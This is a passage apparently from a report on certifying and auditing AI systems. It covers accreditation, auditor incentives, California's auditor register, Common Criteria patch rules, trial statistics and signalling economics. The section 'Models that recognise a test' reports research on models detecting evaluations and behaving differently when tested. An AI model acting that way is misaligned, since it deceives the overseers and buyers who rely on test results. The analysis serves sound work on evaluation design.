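A hospital that relies on this certificate is trusting a certification body it has probably never heard of. That trust is meant to be justified by rules the certification body must follow and by accreditation from an organization that checks that it follows them.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules. A certification body may not act as a consultant on management systems, and if it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. The audit team must collectively understand how AI systems work and what can go wrong with them, and so must the people who review applications and make certification decisions. The standard also covers how much time an audit needs, which matters because a certification body can most easily undercut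 its competitors by sending fewer people for fewer days. Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 began before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so the earliest certificates were issued under the general rules.

National accreditation bodies check the firms that certify others. The ANSI National Accreditation Board is the best known in the United States, and the United Kingdom has UKAS. Accreditation covers particular standards, so a firm accredited for ISO/IEC 27001 needs separate approval for ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation body's staff examine the firm's procedures, read files from completed audits and accompany an audit team on a visit to a client, and they return at intervals. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under an international arrangement, so that a buyer in Japan can rely on a certificate from a firm accredited in the United States.

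Accreditation is a real but limited check. The accreditation body watches only a few of a certification body's audits, and the auditors know which ones. Certification bodies also pay for their accreditation, so the accreditation body depends on fees from the firms it checks, just as they do. This problem is milder in the European Union than in the United States. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, so a firm that dislikes a finding can't easily go elsewhere, whereas the United States has several.

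In most countries, an unaccredited firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a buyer should check that the certificate carries an accreditation body's mark and that the accreditation covers this standard. These checks don't help with a certificate "against the NIST AI RMF", because an accreditation body could take on such a scheme only after a scheme owner had written its requirements and audit rules.

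### Three grades of assurance

A company can support its claim to meet a standard with an accredited audit, a self-assessment, or an assessment by a government agency. CMMC uses all three methods, depending on the sensitivity of the information a contractor handles.

A manipulated test is harder to detect than a missing record. Suppose an engineer at the vendor removes forty difficult scans from the test set before testing a new version of the scan reader, and the detection rate rises above the target. If the vendor attests to its own performance, the removal will come to light only if a colleague looks for it and is willing to report it. An independent auditor might notice if the audit includes comparing the test set with the archive it came from, but an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would normally only confirm that the vendor ran the test and approved the results. A government assessor with legal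 powers could demand the original archive, ask hospitals for their own error records and question the engineer.

| | What it can detect | What it costs | Who bears the blame for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Faults that the company's own staff look for and are willing to report | Staff time | The company that signed the statement |
| Independent audit | Missing records, neglected procedures and, if the assessor runs tests, poor performance | The auditor's fees and staff time, every year | Mainly the company; the auditor risks its reputation and accreditation |
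| Government assessment | All of these, plus some of what the company would prefer to hide, if the law gives assessors the powers | Public money, and long waits if the agency has few assessors | The agency, politically more than in court |

Blame is easiest to assign under self-attestation, because the company vouched for itself. If an audit misses a problem, the company can point to its certificate, and the auditor can reply that it examined only a sample and that management was responsible for the rest. The auditor's contract is with the company and usually limits its liability even to that client, so a hospital that relied on the certificate would find it hard to recover anything from the auditor. Government assessment shifts the blame to an agency that voters can hold responsible, which gives the agency reason to be careful but also to be slow.

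More assurance does not make up for vague requirements. A government inspector has as much trouble as a private one judging whether test conditions were "similar" to deployment, and costs the public more.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose a finer scale for frontier developers, the few companies that develop the most capable models. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Outsiders could use the level to judge how much confidence to place in the auditor's conclusions. An ISO certificate doesn't give them this information, since its wording is the same whether the auditor visited for three days or three weeks.

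The scale would be useful for AI RMF schemes too, since a scheme owner could state the level of assurance next to the list of requirements. But the level of assurance is independent of how demanding the requirements are. A company could obtain the highest level of assurance that it meets a very undemanding standard, and a buyer in a hurry might notice only the level.

### When the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

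An organization seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification chooses among competing certification bodies and pays the one it picks. If it finds that body too strict, it can switch to another when the contract ends. The certification body is then certain to lose the fees, while the harm from a fault it missed would fall mostly on people outside the contract. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that being paid by the client is a potential threat to impartiality.

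Auditors can be under pressure to favor a client without being offered anything like a bribe. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). This pressure matters most in doubtful cases, where an auditor can give the client the benefit of the doubt without lying, and the AI RMF's wording produces a great many of them.

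The best evidence on how much the arrangement between assessor and client matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which under the usual rules the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants, picked at random, were audited under new rules, and the rest carried on as before.

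Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

The researchers also arranged repeat measurements at plants under the old rules to check the auditors' reports. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the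 honesty of particular firms.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The effect is modest, but very few studies of any kind of auditing have measured a reduction in harm.

Two things limit what this experiment implies for AI. The researchers tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell whether random assignment or repeat measurements would work alone. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity or close it. If nobody had acted on the reports, making them honest might have changed nothing.

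The most important limit is that smoke can be measured. A second engineer with the same equipment should get roughly the same number, so an auditor who shades the result risks being caught. The invented requirement for the scan reader in the previous section can be checked in the same way, because a second assessor could rerun the 200 confirmed bleeds and count the misses. A second assessor has no such test for "policies are transparent". A scheme based on judgements like that could assign its auditors at random and pay them centrally, but it would struggle to catch the lenient ones.

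Some American proposals would change who picks the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund those who evaluate AI. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), it objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies select.

### California's register of AI auditors

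California is the first state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, together with SB 813, which creates a voluntary tier of state-designated independent verification organisations. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in the state must be registered with the Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

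A covered audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model that are necessary for compliance with state law. An ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 certification therefore appears to fall outside the definition, and so does a private certificate against the AI RMF, as long as the auditor isn't assessing compliance with a California law. The law that defines the term doesn't require any company to have an audit.

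To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and supplies its contact details, its accreditations, a list of the laws it audits against and a description of its procedures. The description must refer to the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information, along with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Registration is much weaker than accreditation. The law requires auditors to be competent, but the agency does not have to watch them work or test their knowledge before registering them.

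The independence rules are more detailed. A registered auditor may not:

- audit a company in which it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would be expected to impair its objectivity;
- evaluate a system or control that it designed, built or ran for the client;
- assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

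Individual auditors may not look for a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from accepting one for twelve months afterwards. The final text dropped that restriction, so an auditor can apply as soon as the audit ends. Under the law, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a prohibited interest. Without this provision, a literal reading might have banned every auditor that charges its clients, but it also allows clients to keep paying their own auditors, the arrangement that went wrong in Gujarat.

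Each report must set out the audit's scope, objectives and results, and the evidence for those results. It must state whether the company followed its own safety protocols, and list anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess or couldn't access. This list is valuable because an ISO certificate doesn't show what the auditor was unable to see. Where appropriate, the report must also describe measures that would fix each deficiency, which ISO auditors must not do. The auditor signs and dates the report, gives it to the client and keeps the supporting records for ten years. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

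The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence rules and, if they cover the required subjects, its reporting rules. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. For other auditors, enforcement depends on complaints. Members of the public can report misconduct on the agency's website, and audit firms may not silence or punish employees who do so. The agency can then investigate, remove the firm from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. It has no duty to repeat any audits, so a consistently lenient firm with satisfied clients faces little risk of enforcement.

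On 18 September, nine days after signing the law, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved some of the deadlines forward. The agency must now do its main work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Mondaq's summary gives that date in its list of deadlines but 1 May 2027 in an earlier passage, apparently a mix-up with the deadline for the SB 813 criteria. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

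The order also called for expert advice on stronger measures, and the state published its recommendations in November. Under these, the state would license independent verification organisations and revoke the licence of any that loses its independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Developers would still pay the fees, however, and Jefferson Public Radio's account mentions no repeat checks. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the licensed organisations would have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

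None of this is law yet. Saxena reported in late November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Governor Newsom's staff had drafted a bill and that he wanted the legislature to pass it within 30 days, before he left office.

OpenAI supported both September bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, opposed them. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Alliance argued that the bills would set up a California-specific regime for AI auditing and standards while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to regulatory fragmentation.

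The objection applies less to standards than to auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and these may include ISO and NIST standards. An auditor could therefore use the same checklist in California and Illinois. But California sets its own rules for registration, independence and the contents of the report, and the agency may add more professional standards later. If other states copy the idea and change the details, a national audit firm could need several registrations and might have to write up the same work several times.

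### Illinois and the White House accord

In July 2026 Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). According to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios article, each developer must put its own AI safety framework into practice, and the outside auditor reports on whether it did.

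The standard in Illinois is therefore whatever the developer wrote. A company that promises little can easily pass, although it has to make those weak promises under its own name. This is still more than self-attestation, because an outsider checks whether the company kept its word. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, so the audit would cover the system's behaviour as well as the company's paperwork.

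The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has less legal weight than either. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and one page long, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
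2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord sets no standard for the external auditor to apply. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also has no common auditor or single method of testing, and that the companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. The AI RMF would have been an obvious choice, since it already exists and the government wrote it. Using it would not have settled what counts as a pass, but the six auditors would have had the same list of questions.

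Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards.

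Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, calls this gap a "giant loophole" in *Schellman CEO* (2026) and asks who audits the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that firms that do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those that don't. Both would gain business from stricter rules, so their support is unsurprising. But the second argument fits the evidence from Gujarat, where plants had an incentive to prefer an auditor who would report a reading just under the limit.

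## Keeping a certificate accurate when the AI system changes

A certificate describes one thing at one time. A product certificate should state the version, the date and the scope, meaning which parts the assessor examined and for what use. Suppose software that sorts head scans passes its test in March as version 4.2. The certificate covers that version on the scanners used in the test. If the vendor releases version 4.3 in May, a hospital that reads "certified" on the vendor's website has to work out whether the certificate still applies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives the hospital no assurance about version 4.3 either, because its yearly surveillance audits cover the management system.

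### How Common Criteria handles patches

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as passport chips and payment terminals. A laboratory tests the product, a certification body issues the certificate, and the participating countries recognise one another's certificates. The EU runs its own scheme based on the standard, and its consolidated rules (European Commission, 2025) require a certificate to state the product's version and make clear whether it covers the whole product or only parts. A published report gives the version of each component, the settings the laboratory tested and the assumptions about where the product will run.

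Once the vendor fixes a bug, the product is no longer the one that the laboratory tested. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the rulebook of the board that develops Common Criteria, treats any version that differs from the certified one as "changed", including a new release, the certified version with patches, and the same version on a different hardware or software platform. A buyer can then have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a fixed version that is uncertified.

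To keep the certificate, the developer writes an impact analysis report, which lists each change and the evidence it affects. The scheme's authority decides whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the developer's own testing is usually enough, and the authority adds the new version to the certificate's public listing. If it is major, an independent laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate. The US scheme treated an update to CertAgent, a program for issuing digital certificates, as a minor change. CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report* covers this update, which took version 8.0 from patch level 0.3 to 0.4 and for which the developer wrote its analysis in March 2025.

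According to CCDB, there is no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones, a bug fix can be either, and several minor changes can add up to a major one. CCDB's 2021 text generally let a vendor continue with minor changes for up to two years after certification. A newer version dates from February 2024 (CSEC's *Assurance Continuity*, the Swedish scheme's guidance, 2025). In Japan, approval of a minor change does not extend the certificate's life (IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*).

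The EU's definitions, added in December 2025, make any change major if it may weaken the assurance in the certificate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gives the repair of an exploitable vulnerability as an example, so the most urgent patches go through the slowest procedure. The EU scheme reduces this delay by letting a vendor have its patching process certified in advance. The vendor can then release a patch for a critical flaw immediately, provided it sends the patch to the laboratory within five working days.

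### How AI systems change

An AI system can change without any action by the company that holds the certificate, whereas a conventional program changes when somebody ships new code, and the vendor knows the date.

Suppose the vendor of the scan reader also sells an assistant that answers patients' questions, which runs on a general model rented from a large AI company. That company may improve the model without renaming it, and the assistant may then behave differently even though the vendor's code, version number and certificate stay the same. The vendor may learn of the change only from a clinic's complaint, if at all.

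The vendor may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the vendor's own examples. In ordinary software, a developer can usually trace which parts of a program a change affects, and the impact analysis report depends on this. Fine-tuning adjusts numbers that the model uses for every task, so training it to write friendlier appointment letters could also change its answers about drug doses. The vendor would have to test those answers to find out.

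Sometimes an AI system gains new abilities while its model stays the same. An assistant that can only read a clinic's calendar can do little damage by misunderstanding a patient. Once the vendor connects it to a tool for cancelling appointments, the same misunderstanding could lead it to cancel someone's operation.

Inputs can also drift away from the test data, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or patients start to write in another language. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that even a flawless test before release captures "a single moment", while inputs and usage keep changing. This point holds whether or not one accepts the new kind of certification they propose. The Common Criteria rule on new platforms addresses part of the problem, but drift, unlike a platform change, often has no specific date.

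Finally, generative models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Princeton researchers commenting on a NIST draft drew on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 frontier models and argued that evaluators should make reliability an objective separate from accuracy. They call their findings preliminary, but simple arithmetic supports them. If a model answers a question dangerously one time in twenty, a test that asks the question once will miss the problem 95 per cent of the time. An assessor would have to ask it 14 times to have an even chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

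### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose an assessor puts 300 questions to the patients' assistant and finds no dangerous answers. The failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 per cent. If the assistant fails each question independently with probability *p*, the chance of 300 clean answers is (1 − *p*)^300. By convention, the upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is 0.99 per cent. After *n* clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

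If an assistant answers 300 test questions without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. The true figure may be much lower, but the test can't show that. An assistant that fails once in a thousand uses, or 1,000 times a day, would get through the same test without a failure about three times in four. To bring the upper bound down to ten failures a day, the assessor would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

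The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 questions are 30 questions in ten slightly different wordings each, the assistant may get all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong. The test then has closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to nearly 10 per cent.

The assumption that causes certifiers the most trouble is that real use resembles the test. A NIST publication on evaluation statistics separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, an estimate of performance on the wider population of similar questions (Executive Gov). Neither measures performance on other kinds of question. Suppose that one in twenty real conversations is of a kind missing from the test, such as a worried parent describing a child's symptoms in slang, and that the assistant fails 40 per cent of these. It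 would then fail 20,000 times a day, twice the supposed upper bound, even if it made no other mistakes.

### Models that recognise a test

A test that closely resembles real use can still mislead if the system behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

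In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed that frontier models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, although the best model did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). In a study from August 2026, researchers used the internal signals of six models with publicly available weights to train a simple classifier for each model that separates test prompts from deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a score above 0.7 for all six at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

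Even if a model processes two kinds of prompt differently, that does not prove it acts on the difference. Test prompts may be tidier than real ones, and a classifier could be detecting the tidiness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing safety-relevant behaviour as separate questions. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

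*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark whose contact authors work at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains that a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Certification based on a pass mark could therefore approve a dangerous system or reject a harmless one.

If the patients' assistant recognised 240 of the 300 questions as a test and answered those carefully, only the other 60 would be evidence about its ordinary behaviour. By the rule of three, 60 clean trials give an upper bound of about 5 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent that 300 would give. If the assistant recognised all 300 questions, the test would give no bound. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, since the assistant would recognise those too.

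The risk is probably small for the scan reader, which only sorts images, and larger for general models that follow instructions and can reason about their situation. For general models, a scheme owner could require test questions drawn from records of real use and have the assessor check how well the model distinguishes the test from real use. If it does so easily, passing the test means little, and the certificate should not rest on that alone.

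### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

A model can also do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. NIST (2026) has begun to address this with its AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme whose road map is dated 24 July 2026. NIST runs the models itself, on data it does not publish.

Participants who provide data submit an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a meaningful task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Those who provide models learn how their models compare with others on the same data and metrics. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the first three tasks all use vision language models to analyze images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

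The programme opened with only three tests and results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases towards hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains, but has given no dates. NIST will publish a leaderboard showing each model's name, score and measure of uncertainty. NIST sets no pass marks, and its *FAQs* warn against treating a report as an endorsement or expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

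Hidden test data is useful to a certifier because it can be reused. If a group of hospitals supplied scans of confirmed brain bleeds to a test of this kind, the certifier could test each new version of the scan reader on the same cases, which the vendor would not have trained on. The leaderboard would need to show a version and a date beside each score, and the road map includes no plan for either.

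The test owner would also have to limit the number of attempts. Under the hypothetical pass mark for brain bleeds, software that is too weak still passes about once in sixty tries. If a vendor submitted twenty variants of such software and published only the best result, it would have nearly a three in ten chance of a pass, assuming the results were independent.

### Four remedies

Scheme owners have four main ways to keep a certificate in line with the product, and each asks something different of the AI supplier.

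| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses | What the supplier has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Any lasting change, at the next assessment | Everything before the expiry date | Keep the certified version available until then |
| Re-assessment after defined changes | Changes on the list | Silent updates and gradual drift | Announce changes in advance, and give the assessor access to the old and new versions |
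| Continuous monitoring | Drift, and failures that tests did not provoke | Failures that nobody can recognise from the records | Keep records of use and share samples of them |
| Withdrawal after an incident | Serious faults that come to light | Harm already done | Report incidents, identify the version involved and tell customers |

**Expiry** is the simplest method to run. Common Criteria certificates had no end date until June 2019, when the international arrangement limited their validity, with a default of five years. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) describes this as an administrative limit and states that certificates "can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance", because nobody can predict new methods of attack. Five years would be far too long for a model that its supplier replaces every few months. A six-month certificate would fit better, but the vendor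 would have to pay for two assessments a year, and small vendors might give up on certification. The supplier would also have to let customers stay on the old model, which would take up computing capacity it would rather use for the new one.

Re-assessment after changes depends on a list of triggers. For an AI system the list would probably include:

- a new version of the underlying model, or any further training;
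- a new tool, data source or permission;
- a new language, group of users or type of equipment that supplies the inputs;
- a newly published attack that works on similar systems;
- a failure rate above an agreed limit.

Common Criteria has a procedure for new attacks on an unchanged product. The laboratory searches the product for weaknesses again. Under the EU's rules, a product that does worse than before loses its certificate, though it may receive a new one with a different scope. Common Criteria also lets the developer argue on paper that a change to the product is minor. This works poorly for AI, because the developer often can't predict a change's effects from its description.

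The EU's pre-approved patching process is a better model. The scheme owner and the supplier could agree in advance on a test with hidden data and a limit on how far any result may fall. If a new version passed, the supplier could release it immediately and report to the certification body within a few days. If it failed, it would need a full assessment.

Monitoring is the only remedy that examines real use, so it avoids the problems of both drift and evaluation awareness. A sample of 300 is also more useful here. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen conversations each day and the failure rate rises to 1 per cent, they have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day. But they must be able to recognise a failure. They can with the scan reader, because a radiologist eventually reads every scan. By contrast, a patient who receives bad advice may close the window, and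 the record will look like any other. Sharing conversations with an outside reviewer also raises medical privacy problems.

FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, already requires security monitoring, but methods for monitoring AI behaviour are less settled. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on the subject in 2025. The resulting report (NIST, 2026), published in March, describes gaps, barriers and open questions, and records repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. A scheme owner who requires monitoring of AI behaviour today would have to develop much of the method themselves.

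Withdrawal works only if the certification body hears about the fault. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, so a scheme would have to require the supplier by contract to report them. Such a duty could follow the EU's Common Criteria scheme, under which a company whose product no longer meets the requirements has at most 30 days to propose a remedy. The certification body can suspend the certificate, normally for up to 42 days, and the company must tell its customers and the public why. National authorities also check a sample of at least 4 per cent of certificates every year, so enforcement does not depend entirely on complaints.

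Under one EU rule, the certification body must withdraw a product's certificate if the company cannot fix an exploitable vulnerability. This rule would be hard to copy for AI systems, because developers can make it harder to talk a chatbot out of its instructions but have not found a way to make it impossible. Applied strictly, the rule might leave no general assistant with a certificate. A scheme owner would have to set a tolerable rate of successful attacks instead, and the assessor would again have to estimate a small probability from a limited number of trials.

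All four remedies are harder when the certificate holder rents its model from another company. The EU scheme addresses a similar problem with composite products, which are built on other certified products. A company that learns of a possible flaw affecting a composite product must warn the holders of the certificates that depend on it. An AI equivalent would require a model's supplier to warn every certified vendor that builds on the model. A small vendor is unlikely to get a large AI company to promise this in a private contract. The scheme owner could instead refuse to certify products built on models whose suppliers won't give these warnings. That would put some commercial pressure on the suppliers if enough buyers wanted the certificate.

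## When a certificate earns a company a better reputation

Suppliers will accept audits, monitoring and warnings only if customers reward them for it. Customers have reason to do so only if a certificate helps them tell careful suppliers from careless ones. A certificate can be honest, accredited and up to date and still not help them do this.

### Lemons and signals

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970, using second-hand cars. The seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse and the price falls further.

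The same can happen with software that reads head scans. To use invented figures, suppose a careful vendor tests every release and spends $280,000 a year to serve a hospital, while a careless vendor skips the tests and spends $150,000. A hospital that could tell them apart would pay the careful vendor $350,000 a year and the careless one $200,000. It can't tell them apart, but it knows that half of the vendors are careless, so it offers the average, $275,000. The careful vendor would lose $5,000 a year on every hospital, so it leaves the market. Hospitals then realise that only careless vendors are left and pay $200,000.

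In 1973 Michael Spence, another economist, worked out the conditions under which a signal can solve this problem. His example was education, which employers can use to pick out able workers if studying is harder for the less able. A signal is informative only if it is harder or more expensive for poor performers to obtain than for good ones, by enough that poor performers decide against it.

A certificate that convinces the hospital raises the price from 200 to 350, so it is worth 150. The careful vendor already has its test records and pays 60 in fees and staff time. The careless vendor would have to run the tests it skipped and sit through repeat audits, which would cost it 250. The careful vendor gains 90 by certifying and the careless one would lose 100, so only the careful vendor certifies. It now earns 10 on each hospital after all its costs and stays in business.

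If the auditors stop opening the test records and only check that the vendor has a testing policy, the careless vendor can get certified for 100. While the certificate is still worth 150, that vendor gains 50 by certifying, so both vendors certify and hospitals learn nothing from the certificate. Hospitals that notice go back to paying 275. After paying for its certificate, the careful vendor is left with 215, less than it received before the scheme existed.

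A strict audit can also stop working if the certificate becomes more valuable. If a large hospital chain refuses all uncertified suppliers, the certificate may be worth 300, and the careless vendor will find it worth spending 250 to get it. It might spend the money on the missing tests, which would be a good result, or on deceiving the auditor. The audit therefore has to be harder to cheat when the certificate is worth more.

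Measured pass marks are a good way to make certification cost more for poor performers. If each attempt at the invented 200-bleed test uses fresh scans and costs 20, a vendor whose software finds 90 per cent of bleeds would spend about 1,200 on average to pass, and one whose software finds 95 per cent would spend about 29. A control that only requires "mechanisms" for testing costs both vendors roughly the same, and a certificate built on the AI RMF's outcomes as NIST wrote them would have this weakness.

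### Privacy seals

Privacy seals for websites were an early test of the theory. From the late 1990s, companies such as TRUSTe sold seals that a site could show on its registration and payment pages. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such private schemes as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether the sites with seals deserved them. He used SiteAdvisor's safety ratings for about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor was a company that tested sites with automated systems. One system gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. Another installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware.

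| Seal | Popular sites with the seal | Untrustworthy among them | Untrustworthy among sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to show that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. A visitor who understood this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the TRUSTe seal.

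The gap between sites with and without seals shrank but remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and then looked only at sites with forms or downloads. These checks address the possibility that the gap arises because big commercial sites both buy seals and have more features that can fail a test.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies but did not restrict bundled advertising software or the number of emails a site could send. Edelman answers that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That is probably true, but part of his result still reflects weak requirements rather than weak checking. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

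TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. If the worst sites are the most eager to buy a seal, a certifier can reject 12 per cent of applicants, improve the rest a little, and still certify a group that is worse than average.

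TRUSTe did little to enforce its standards after certifying a company. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Its terms also prohibited users from relying on its certifications. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping yearly re-checks in more than 1,000 cases, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

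Fully informed buyers would ignore such a seal, and sites would then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that seals survive because some users are naive and others learn slowly. The first members, which included well-known and respectable companies, gave the seal a good reputation, from which later applicants could benefit. Edelman's historical figures fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. But he had to judge past members by their current behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the comparison between sites.

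BBBOnLine, the competing seal, required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its three bad sites look much better than TRUSTe's fifty, but the difference from sites without the seal is not statistically significant. If BBBOnLine had chosen its 287 sites at random, about seven would have been bad on average, and three or fewer would have been bad about 7 per cent of the time.

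The stricter seal had a better record than TRUSTe's and cost sites about as much, up to 7,000 dollars a year. But it had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and the programme later stopped accepting new applicants.

The sites may still have gained. Edelman cites a finding from research on comparison-shopping websites that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. A seller can therefore profit from buying a seal that gives customers no useful information.

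### How investors react to ISO/IEC 27001

Share prices offer another way to measure reputation. In an event study, researchers use the market's movement to estimate how a company's share price would have changed without an announcement, then subtract that estimate from the actual change in the few days around the announcement. They treat the difference, called the abnormal return, as a measure of how investors judged the news.

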